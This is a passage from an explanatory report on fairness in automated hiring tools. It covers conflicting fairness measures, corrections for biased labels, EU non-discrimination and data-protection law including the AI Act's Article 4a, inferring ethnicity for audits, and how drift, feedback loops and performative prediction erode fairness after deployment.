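Amsterdam's first model looks biased against either Dutch or non-Dutch applicants, depending on the measure. Among the applicants it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others did not warrant investigation, which suggests it was harder on the Dutch. But among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 25.9% of the Dutch and 43.9% of the others, which suggests the opposite.

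Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures. For a hiring tool, the most common are these:

- Demographic parity requires the tool to select the same share of each group, whoever is qualified: $P(\text{invite} \mid A) = P(\text{invite} \mid B)$.
- Equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group, which means equal false rejection rates. Equalised odds adds that it must also wrongly invite the same share of unqualified people.
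- Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. If the tool gives 100 people from either group a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70 of them should be.

If the groups differ in recorded outcomes, only a tool that predicts perfectly can satisfy both calibration and equalised odds. Suppose the records count 400 of 1,000 people in group A as qualified and 300 of 1,000 in group B. The tool again sorts them into "strong" and "weak". Its ratings are calibrated, because in both groups 70% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones are qualified. Employers invite the applicants rated strong.

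| | Rated strong | Rated weak | Qualified people turned down | Unqualified people invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 600 | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 160 of 300 (53%) | 60 of 700 (9%) |

The average of a calibrated score has to match the share of qualified people in the group. Group B therefore gets lower scores on average, so more of its qualified people fall below the cut-off and fewer of its unqualified people score above it.

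A poor model can sometimes improve on several measures of bias at once, although perfect equality on all of them is mathematically impossible. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes a little too far in concluding that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. The conflict also depends on the recorded outcomes. If the groups are equally qualified and the difference between 40% and 30% comes entirely from biased recruiters, the measures do not conflict when they are calculated from the true outcomes.

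### Constraining the training

A fairness constraint limits which models the training process may choose. For equal opportunity, training solves

$$\min_{h} \; \text{error}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(h=1 \mid y=1, A) = P(h=1 \mid y=1, B)$$

where $h$ is the model's decision and $y$ is the label, with 1 for "invite". Measured against the labels, a constraint can never lower the error. But Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that when the labels are biased, this constraint can lead training to the rule that is most accurate in reality.

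Suppose recruiters in the example tool's records had rejected 150 of the 250 qualified people in group B instead of 100. Most qualified people in group B would then have the label "reject", so a model that can tell the groups apart would make 50 fewer errors against the records by rejecting them all than by inviting them all. Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that invites nobody labelled "invite" in group B would also have to invite nobody labelled "invite" in group A, which would add 2,850 errors there. Inviting every qualified person in both groups would produce fewer errors.

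The correct rule satisfies the constraint even on biased records, provided that qualified people were unfairly rejected at random. Those still labelled "invite" are then a random sample of all qualified people, so the model finds the same share of both. Equalised odds would exclude the correct rule. In the tool's original records, inviting every qualified person means inviting 17% of the people labelled "reject" in group A and 29% in group B. Equalised odds counts these invitations as unequal errors, although each corrects a past mistake.

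Reweighing also works in Blum and Stangl's model if the only problem is either flipped labels or missing qualified people from group B, but it can fail when both occur. Demographic parity fails when qualified people are missing, because the correct rule then selects a smaller share of the group B applicants who remain. Blum and Stangl also list demographic parity as inadequate for flipped labels, but that does not seem to follow from their model, since changing a label does not change who applied.

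For flipped labels alone, the equal opportunity result holds if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0$$

Here $r$ is group B's share of the data, $\eta$ is how often the best rule is wrong, and $\nu$ is the share of group B's positive labels that recruiters changed to negative. With $r = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.6$, the left side is about 0.75, so the condition holds easily. When group B makes up at most a third of the data and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the condition holds for any value of $\nu$.

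The other assumptions are harder to meet. The groups must be equally qualified, the best rule must be equally accurate for both, and group A's labels must be free of this bias. The model must be able to use or infer group membership. The data must also be unlimited, whereas the example tool has 500 applications from group B. For hiring, the most doubtful assumption is that recruiters' unfair rejections were random. If recruiters mainly rejected qualified people with foreign diplomas, most of the remaining "invite" labels belong to people with domestic ones, and a model that rejects everyone with a foreign diploma could appear to satisfy equal opportunity.

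*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, if the bias meets certain conditions and the most accurate model in the class is fair and robust. A provider would still need some reason to believe that the most accurate model has these properties.

These theorems also concern yes-or-no decisions. In the tool's original records, qualified people have an 80% chance of being labelled "invite" in group A and a 60% chance in group B. A model that picks the more likely label would invite all of them, but a ranking by predicted chance would still place qualified people in group B below those in group A.

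### Adjusting the thresholds

The provider can also leave the model alone and change the score that a person needs. For equal opportunity, it chooses thresholds $t_A$ and $t_B$ such that

$$P(s \geq t_A \mid y=1, A) = P(s \geq t_B \mid y=1, B)$$

where $s$ is the score. This needs no retraining, but someone must know each applicant's group at the moment of decision. Reweighing needs that information only for the training data.

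In the table above, equal opportunity would mean lowering group B's false rejection rate from 53% to group A's 30%. Employers would have to invite 350 of the 800 weak applicants from group B as well as the 200 strong ones. Only 38% of the people invited from group B would count as qualified, compared with 70% in group A, and the share of group B's unqualified applicants who are invited would rise from 9% to 49%. If the records understate how many people in group B are qualified, some of these apparent mistakes are good decisions, but employers can't tell from the records how many.

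*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps one threshold for everyone because in many tightly regulated fields, separate thresholds for protected groups count as unlawful "disparate treatment", a term from US law. A lower common threshold would also reduce false rejections in both groups, but would require more interviews.

### How the methods compare

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, corrections before training work with almost any model but offer few guarantees about how much accuracy will be lost. Constraints during training usually give the best balance between accuracy and the chosen fairness measure. Corrections after training are the most versatile, because they don't require access to the model's inner workings.

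Experiments have not shown any one method to be best in every case. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that how well sample weights work depends on which fairness measure the developer is trying to improve. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares language models with eight established methods, which include corrections at every stage and combinations of them, and concludes that language models are not a cure-all.

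A correction can also narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for all of them. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites research on image tasks in which mitigation methods did this, and notes a lack of similar studies on tabular data, where each person is a row of recorded facts. If the ranking tool's false rejection rates rose from 10% in one group and 30% in the other to 35% in both, the gap would disappear but both groups would be worse off. A provider should therefore compare each group's rate before and after the correction. It should also test on labels it trusts, because a method that corrects biased labels may look less accurate when tested against those same labels.

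### Is it lawful to treat the groups differently?

If group B has a lower threshold, two people with the same score can get different results because of their group. That looks like direct discrimination against the person from group A, whatever the employer's motive. The employer could answer that the lower threshold is lawful positive action, or that it gives no preference because the original scores were wrong.

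Positive action means giving a disadvantaged group specific advantages to make up for existing inequality. EU law allows member states to permit it but, in general, does not require it. The Court of Justice has set the limits mainly in cases about women in public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected automatic priority for women who were as qualified as their male competitors. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted such a priority because the rule contained a saving clause, which allowed a man to be chosen if his individual circumstances justified it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that gave a sufficiently qualified woman priority over a better-qualified man.

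Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argue that hiring systems which equalise selection rates fail these tests. Such a system makes no objective assessment, because it changes how much people's qualifications count before it compares anyone, and it has no saving clause. They think the choice of technique doesn't matter, because editing the data, constraining the training and adjusting the output all have the same effect. They call such systems "a high-tech evasion of law". Poe (2023) made much the same argument in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*.

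Weerts and colleagues accept much of this. Where the groups really differ in qualifications and the scores measure those qualifications well, they too compare group-specific thresholds to quotas and expect most such thresholds to be unlawful. But they think the system could use a tie-breaker, treating scores within 0.05 of each other as equal and preferring the under-represented group among those applicants, as long as a human can effectively override the preference.

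Their disagreement is about systems whose labels are biased. If a recruiter who undervalues women discriminates, so does a model that copies the recruiter, and correcting the model only removes an advantage that men should not have had. They point to a 2023 opinion of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on the dating app Breeze. Breeze had asked whether adjusting its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would be preferential treatment. The institute decided that it would not, and that Breeze had to take measures.

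Poe and El Mestari acknowledge that a fairness constraint sometimes raises accuracy when the data are unrepresentative, but they attribute this to "happenstance". Blum and Stangl's theorem weakens that argument by specifying conditions under which the improvement is predictable. The legal dispute largely depends on whether those conditions hold for a particular employer, which is a question of fact. A provider could make a good case for correcting its labels if blind reviews showed that recruiters had passed over 40% of the qualified people in group B. The case would be much weaker for a provider that lowered a threshold only to make the totals match.

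How the provider uses group membership probably matters too. Weerts and colleagues consider it less risky to use group membership in training, for example by oversampling a group, than to add points to someone's score. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court ruled that insurers could not use sex as a stand-in for life expectancy or driving behaviour when setting premiums.

Interviews may be a special case, which matters for a tool that selects people to interview. Müller (2023), in *Fairness in Machine Learning as 'Algorithmic Positive Action'*, reads the *Badeck* judgment of 2000 as allowing fixed quotas for job interviews and traineeships, because these only give access to the labour market. Poe describes the interview rule more narrowly, as a guaranteed interview for women who meet all the conditions for a post in a sector where they are under-represented. According to the *Judgment of the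 Court of Justice in Case C-158/97* (2000), the state of Hesse could reserve half of certain training places for women because men could get similar training in the private sector.

*Badeck* might support an employer that interviews every qualified applicant from group B, especially if it adds interview places to do so. But the case concerned a state law for the public service, and the Court's rulings on positive action in employment have dealt only with sex. It is uncertain how far they extend to ethnicity, or to a private employer in a country whose law doesn't provide for positive action.

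The AI Act does not resolve the dispute. Deman argues in a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), that the Act regulates bias as a technical matter and leaves discrimination to existing equality law. Meeting a fairness measure does not settle the legal question either. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) notes that a court looks at all the circumstances and may still find discrimination, or may find that a disadvantage is justified.

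Technical standards have offered little help so far. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) found that the documents then available avoided the contested question of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* gives the scope of the draft European standard, which includes bias unwanted by the provider and deployer "according to their specification". That wording seems to leave them much of the choice about which bias counts as unwanted.

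### Not building the system

Sometimes the right response is to abandon the project. If the provider has no better target and cannot obtain trustworthy judgements on even a sample of cases, it cannot find out whether reweighing, a constraint or a new threshold has made the tool fairer, so it has little basis for claiming that it has reduced the risk.

But abandoning a tool does not remove the bias from the decisions. When Amsterdam ended its pilot, it went back to the caseworkers' process, which the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back was also a decision. An employer that gives up on a ranking tool likewise returns to the kind of decisions that made the labels unfair, unless it changes how its recruiters work, for example by hiding names or using work samples.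 Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

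## When may developers use data on ethnicity, health or religion to look for bias?

The provider of the ranking tool cannot calculate a false rejection rate for group B unless it knows which applicants belong to group B. Several of the corrections for biased labels need the same information. If the groups are ethnic, EU data protection law restricts how the provider may use it. The restriction protects people from anyone who might use the data to discriminate against them, but it also makes discrimination by a model harder to find.

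### Special categories of data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify a person; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

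The list only partly matches the characteristics that equality law protects. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) that age and gender are not on it, so a provider can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Nationality is not on the list either, but it is a poor substitute for ethnicity because many members of ethnic minorities are citizens of the country they live in.

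The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that special category data includes information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, such as a partner's name that reveals someone's sexual orientation. A provider that infers ethnicity from surnames therefore probably needs an exception too.

One exception is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and an applicant may fear that refusing will count against them. The AI Act relies on another exception, which covers processing that EU or national law permits for reasons of substantial public interest.

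### The six conditions

The original Act put its permission in Article 10(5). The amendments of July 2026 deleted that paragraph and moved its content to a new Article 4a, as the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under Article 4a(1), providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of data, to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 tells them to look for. They must meet all six of these conditions:

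- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) The provider technically limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, such as replacing names with codes.
- (c) Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
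- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) The provider's GDPR records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not have worked.

*My Kind of Woman* (2024) interprets condition (a) as requiring the provider to try synthetic or anonymised data first. The wording doesn't clearly require a failed attempt, so a good explanation of why such data could not work may be enough.

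Condition (d) is awkward for the ranking tool because employers, not the provider, deal with the applicants. If an employer collects data on ethnicity under Article 4a, it apparently cannot pass the individual answers to the provider. Read literally, the condition would also bar an independent auditor from seeing them. Condition (e) means a provider may have to collect new data to test the next version of its system.

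These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR, so the provider still needs a legal basis for the processing and must tell people about it. It also cannot use the data for other purposes. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and later uses them for marketing, which would break both the GDPR and the AI Act.

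*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* objects that the permission leaves too much to providers, who could interpret it inconsistently or to suit themselves. This is a fair concern, because the provider is the first to judge whether using the data is "strictly necessary". Condition (f) at least requires the provider to write down its reasons, which a regulator can later check.

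### Who else may use the permission, and since when

The old permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

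The paragraph states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. An employer that uses the ranking tool may therefore test it on data about ethnicity, but Article 4a does not require this. By contrast, Article 10 will require the provider to examine its data for bias.

Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, because it is in a chapter of the Act that already applied and the amendments set no later date for it. Recital 9 could be read as setting the date at 2 August instead, but this makes no difference now. If the permission had stayed in Article 10, the amendments would have postponed it together with the duties. Providers of Annex III systems can now use it to prepare for those duties, which begin for them in December 2027.

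### The dispute over "strictly"

The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would have loosened the test. Processing by providers of high-risk systems would only have had to be "necessary", while processing by everyone else would have had to be "necessary and proportionate".

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded on 20 January 2026 in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported a wider permission in principle, reasoning that using sensitive data creates risks for the people concerned, but undetected bias may create a wider risk for everyone the system later assesses. But they wanted to restore the "strictly necessary" requirement for all users of the permission. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to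 limit the permission to cases where the possible harm was "sufficiently serious". They also asked for concrete examples, and for clarity on whether the new paragraph merely allowed tests for bias or required them.

The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, restored the strict test in its recitals and predicted that the permission would apply less often to systems that are not high-risk. The final regulation dropped that prediction, kept the strict test in both paragraphs, and added the example of permits and the sentence ruling out a new obligation. The authorities therefore got most of what they asked for, although the law contains no separate "sufficiently serious" threshold.

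Civil society groups have reasons to worry about both too little data and too much. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, argued before the change that uncertainty about how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together made it important to develop tests that need no demographic data. Equality bodies investigating a complaint also struggle without such data, because they cannot compare groups if nobody has recorded who belongs to them.

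### Asking people

The simplest way to learn someone's ethnicity is to ask. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn tests its ranking systems for racial bias in the United States. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, and they differ systematically from the rest. When LinkedIn adjusted statistically for who had answered, its estimates got the direction of the bias right but were not reliable on its size.

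For the ranking tool, measuring group B's false rejection rate to within three percentage points required data on about 780 qualified people. At a response rate of 6%, a developer would have to ask 13,000 to get that many answers. A question on an application form would probably get a higher response rate, but the survey may still miss many of the people the tool treats worst if applicants who expect discrimination tend to leave the question blank.

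### Guessing from names and addresses

US companies and regulators often infer race instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a surname with a place of residence to estimate the probability that someone belongs to a particular group. With only two groups, the probability for group B is:

$$\frac{n_B\,h_B}{n_B\,h_B + n_A\,h_A}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the shares of people with that surname who belong to each group, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the shares of each group who live in that place.

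Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and that 3% of group B and 1% of group A live in a certain district. The probability that someone with that surname who lives in that district belongs to group B is (0.4 × 0.03) / (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01), or about 67%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is not quite true, because relatives often live near one another.

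In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postal area. They then measured how much higher premiums were for minority groups than for white voters, first using each voter's stated race and then using the method's most likely race for that voter.

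| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Stated race | Effect of mislabelling alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The method labelled 81% of all voters correctly, but it labelled 32% of Black voters as white. If such errors had been unrelated to premiums within each group, they would have mixed the groups and shrunk the gap for Black voters by about a third, as the middle column shows. Instead, the gap measured with inferred race was 29% too large.

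This is probably because address influenced both the guess and the premium. Black voters in mostly white areas were more likely to be labelled white, and white voters in mostly Black areas were more likely to be labelled Black, so the inferred groups were more segregated by area than the real ones. This study was especially prone to the problem because its premiums varied only by area, age and gender. A tool that doesn't use addresses might distort the result less, or in the other direction.

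The ranking tool could have either problem. Suppose 700 qualified people in group A and 300 in group B apply for jobs, and the tool wrongly rejects 8% of those in group A and 24% of those in group B. The provider infers group membership from names and gets it right for 90% of group A and 75% of group B.

| | "Group A" | "Group B" | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 56 of 700 (8%) | 72 of 300 (24%) | 16 points |
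| Inferred, errors unrelated to rejection | 68 of 705 (10%) | 60 of 295 (20%) | 11 points |
| Inferred, tool penalises names typical of group B | 46 of 705 (7%) | 82 of 295 (28%) | 21 points |

In the last row, the tool mostly rejects people whose names sound like group B names, whichever group they are really in. The provider's method assigns these people to group B, so the gap looks larger than it is. With a limit of, say, 15 points, the same tool would pass in the second row and fail in the third.

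*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) separates the error into its sources and explains when inferring group membership overstates a gap and when it understates one. Using probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group avoids some of these errors but not all. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that providers generally cannot determine the size of a disparity from proxies alone. They may still be able to calculate a range of possible values.

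*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) offers a correction that assumes surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, residence and other recorded facts are accounted for. That assumption is doubtful for a tool that reads CVs, because its output may depend on the surname itself.

Developers in Europe also face the problem of what to infer. Osoba and colleagues rely on US census tables and six official categories. They doubt that the method would transfer easily to the EU, where the relevant differences may be in migration status, religion, or Roma or African descent, depending on the country.

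### Third parties and encrypted tests

When developers lack data on a characteristic such as ethnicity, a trusted third party that already holds it can provide better evidence of bias than guesses can. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used an algorithm to help choose which students to check for wrongly claimed grants. It gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), early evidence that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background relied on surnames and assessments. The national statistics office then supplied figures on students' origins, which showed that students of non-European descent received more visits even when their risk score was low.

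Algorithm Audit received only group totals, so it could compare groups without learning any student's origin. The government apologised and set aside €61 million for compensation.

Holstege and colleagues later used the case to try out a method that needs no group data. It repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics and tests whether one cluster fares significantly worse than the rest. The cluster that fared worst contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the groups known to be at a disadvantage. But the algorithm being examined scored students on those same characteristics, and the researchers needed the official figures to link the cluster to migration background. The method is therefore better at suggesting where to look for discrimination than at proving it.

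A private provider may not find a statistics office willing to help. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* noted that the draft permission did not provide for data brokers to collect sensitive data for providers. Article 4a does not provide for this either.

Encryption can reduce how much data anyone has to share. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes Recital 69 of the Act, which mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data so that the raw data need not move. At LinkedIn, one team holds estimates of members' race and another holds the ranking results. They match their records through doubly encrypted identifiers. The second team encrypts its results in a form that still allows addition. The first team weights the encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up, and the second team decrypts only the totals.

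On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the true values. The encryption therefore adds almost no error, but it cannot remove errors in the race estimates, which are based mainly on surnames and addresses. Two tests of live systems found no significant racial disparity. This is only moderately reassuring, because members whose race is hard to infer from their names and addresses pull any measured gap towards zero. The system was also expensive to build, and Osoba and colleagues report that testing it cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one party.

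### Synthetic data

Swapping names on invented CVs uses nobody's sensitive data, but it cannot replace measuring error rates on real applicants. A generator could produce realistic applicants from each group only if it had learned how the groups' applications differ, which requires real applications labelled by group. A provider could cite this under condition (a) to justify using real data.

### A possible arrangement for the ranking tool

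Employers could do the counting themselves. After each hiring round, an employer would invite applicants to state their ethnicity, store the answers apart from their applications, and use them only to count how many qualified people from each group the tool had turned down. It would send the provider those totals, for example 45 of 150 in group B, and delete the answers. If the groups are large enough that nobody can identify an individual, the totals are no longer personal data, so condition (d) should not prevent the employer from sharing them.

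The provider could then add up the totals from many employers to get a far larger sample than any one of them has. But Article 4a does not oblige employers to take part, so the provider would have to require the counts in its contracts.

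## Why does a system that passed its tests become less accurate or less fair in use?

Suppose that after the provider's repairs, the ranking tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants from group A and 12% of those from group B. The provider measured these rates on the people in the test. After release, the applicants, the jobs and the employers' software keep changing, while the tool keeps applying the pattern it learned. Drift is any such change that affects how well the tool works.

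### Three kinds of drift

A model links inputs $X$, such as the contents of an application, to an outcome $Y$, such as whether the applicant could do the job. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a paper on AI in radiology, distinguishes three kinds of change that also apply to hiring.

| Kind of drift | What changes | In a hospital | For the ranking tool |
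|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, $P(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same | The population gets older | A factory closes, and many people with 30-year careers apply |
| Prior probability shift | The share of positive outcomes, $P(Y)$, while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same | An epidemic makes a disease more common | A recession raises the share of applicants who are qualified |
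| Concept drift | The link between inputs and outcomes, $P(Y \mid X)$ | The hospital changes how it diagnoses a condition | Applicants use chatbots, so a polished letter no longer indicates a good writer |

With covariate shift, the right score for each application stays the same, but the tool receives more applications of a kind it may have learned little about. With prior probability shift, the scores become wrong. If the share of qualified applicants rises from 50% to 70%, an application that was correctly scored at 70% should now score 84%. This also changes the link between inputs and outcomes, so the categories overlap. Real events tend to combine them too. Chatbots, for example, change both what letters look like and what they indicate.

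The share of qualified people can also change in one group only. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that in this case some fairness measures stay the same for a fixed model, while others can drift. Suppose the tool selects 88% of the qualified people in group B and 20% of the unqualified, and the qualified share of the group falls from 50% to 30%. The false rejection rate stays at 12% because it depends only on qualified people, whose applications look the same as before. But the tool now selects 40% of group B instead of 54%, and only 65% of those it selects are qualified, down from 81%. A provider that monitored only false rejections would miss these changes.

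This result assumes a fixed cut-off. An employer with a fixed number of interview places has to raise the cut-off when more people apply, and that increases false rejections even if the model and the mix of applicants stay the same.

### Changes inside the organisation

An employer can cause drift by changing the data it collects. Suppose it adds a compulsory question about career breaks to its application form. In the training data, few applicants mentioned a break, and those who did had usually taken a long one. The same kinds of people still apply, but now everyone who took three months of parental leave reports it, and the tool marks them down as if they had been away for years.

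*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that anaesthetists at one hospital began recording patients' ASA score, a rating of fitness for surgery, more often when the pandemic started. They kept doing so even as the mix of patients returned almost to normal. A model that had learned to treat a missing score as a sign of a routine case could misjudge patients after such a change.

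Software updates can also make a system less accurate or less fair. A new version of the program that reads CVs may extract job titles differently, and a supplier may update the language model a tool depends on. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* therefore lists errors in third-party systems among the things providers should consider.

A deployer can also start using the tool on people it was not built for. If the provider designed it for hiring office staff and an employer uses it to hire warehouse staff, the problem is much the same as a mismatch at release, but it appears later and the provider may not know about it.

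### How an average hides the harm

Suppose an employer's new form replaces a free-text box for qualifications with a list of domestic diplomas. The tool reads group A's applications more reliably than before and group B's less reliably. Group A's false rejection rate falls from 8% to 5.5%, while group B's rises from 12% to 18%. With 2,000 qualified applicants, 30% of them from group B, the results are:

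| | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected at release | Wrongly rejected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,400 | 112 (8%) | 77 (5.5%) |
| Group B | 600 | 72 (12%) | 108 (18%) |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 184 (9.2%) | 185 (9.25%) |

The overall rate has barely changed, with only one more wrongful rejection in 2,000 cases. But the gap between the groups has grown from 4 to 12.5 percentage points, and group B's share of the wrongful rejections has risen from 39% to 58%.

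*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing clinical risk models, likewise warns that fairness can get worse after release while overall performance looks stable.

### Feedback loops

Retraining on recent data seems the obvious remedy for drift, but the tool's own rankings help determine which recent data exist.

Suppose half of all applicants can do the job, whether their diploma is foreign or domestic. The first version of the tool puts this chance at 50% for people with a domestic diploma, which is correct, and at 40% for people with a foreign one, which is too low. The loop then works as follows:

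1. The employer interviews only people whose estimated chance is at least 45%, so nobody with a foreign diploma gets an interview or a job.
2. After a year, the provider collects data on how well the new employees perform. None of them has a foreign diploma.
3. The provider retrains the tool. The new data contain nothing that would correct the 40%, so the estimate stays where it was.
4. The provider tests the new version on the same employees. It does well, because the test includes only people whom the tool had judged correctly.

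If the first version had estimated the chance at 60%, the employer would have hired people with foreign diplomas, half of them would have done well, and retraining would have lowered the estimate to 50%. The loop therefore tends to correct overestimates of an applicant's chance and preserve underestimates. The result is worse if the labels are interview decisions instead of performance, because every applicant with a foreign diploma is then labelled "reject" and the next version estimates their chance at close to zero.

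*FairSense* (2025) simulates a lending system over time. In one example, a feedback loop increases the difference between two groups until the system breaches demographic parity, which a test on the first day would have missed.

### Simulations of predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known analysis of such loops. It models software that uses records of past crimes to decide where police should patrol, with one officer and two areas, A and B. In the model, an urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour.

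The basic model makes three simplifying assumptions:

- The system keeps only a count of crimes in each area.
- Residents report nothing, so all records come from patrols.
- The officer finds crimes at the true rate in both areas, which is generous to the system.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the records at the start. The system never learns that the areas are alike. If a visit to area A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time, the officer eventually spends all their time in B. The expected share of new records that come from A is

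$$\frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the crime rates. Starting from equal numbers, B supplies 52.4% of the new records. It then gets slightly more than half of the patrols, which produce a still larger share of the records.

According to estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, which the researchers also used, one area should have received 56.7% of the patrols when paired with a second area and 61.0% when paired with a third. In both simulations, it ended up with all the patrols. The error was much smaller when crimes reported by residents were added and given the same weight as crimes discovered by police. The researchers' formula then gives shares of about 60% and 66%.

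They also used the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, to simulate a year of patrols 300 times. The patrol shares fluctuated widely and did not settle at the right level.

The proposed fix is to discard some of the records. If police go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B, so the number of visits no longer affects the comparison. With this change, the urn model settled at the true crime rates, and PredPol's predictions varied around them.

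These are simulations, so they do not show that any city's patrols followed this pattern. The repair also depends on police finding crimes at the true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work without that assumption. If officers stop more people per hour in one area, the remaining records still exaggerate crime there.

They name hiring as a parallel case, but the repair is harder to apply there. It would mean giving extra weight to employees whom the tool had been unlikely to select. Under a strict cut-off, people with foreign diplomas have no chance of selection, so there are no such employees to give extra weight to. The employer would have to interview some applicants from below the cut-off, such as a small random sample.

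### Predictions that change what they predict

In the policing model, patrols affect which crimes police record but not how many crimes people commit. Other predictions change the outcome itself, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls them performative.

Suppose a lender charges people more if its model predicts that they are likely to default, and the higher cost makes default more likely. In one group, 5% would default without the surcharge, and the surcharge raises that rate by half the predicted risk. If the model first predicts 20%, then 15% default. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, and 12.5% default. After many rounds, both the prediction and the default rate settle at 10%.

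The researchers call such a resting point performatively stable. Formally, a model with parameters $\theta^*$ is stable if

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $D(\theta^*)$ is the data that arise when people act on that model's predictions and $\ell$ measures the error. In other words, the model is the best fit for the data it helps to create, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

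A stable model can still do harm. When the default rate settles at 10%, the lender's predictions are right on average, but the surcharge causes half of the defaults. If another group has the same underlying risk of 5% but smaller savings, so that the surcharge adds 0.6 times the predicted risk instead of 0.5, its default rate settles at 12.5%. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find the model well calibrated for both groups and might conclude that the second group was inherently riskier.

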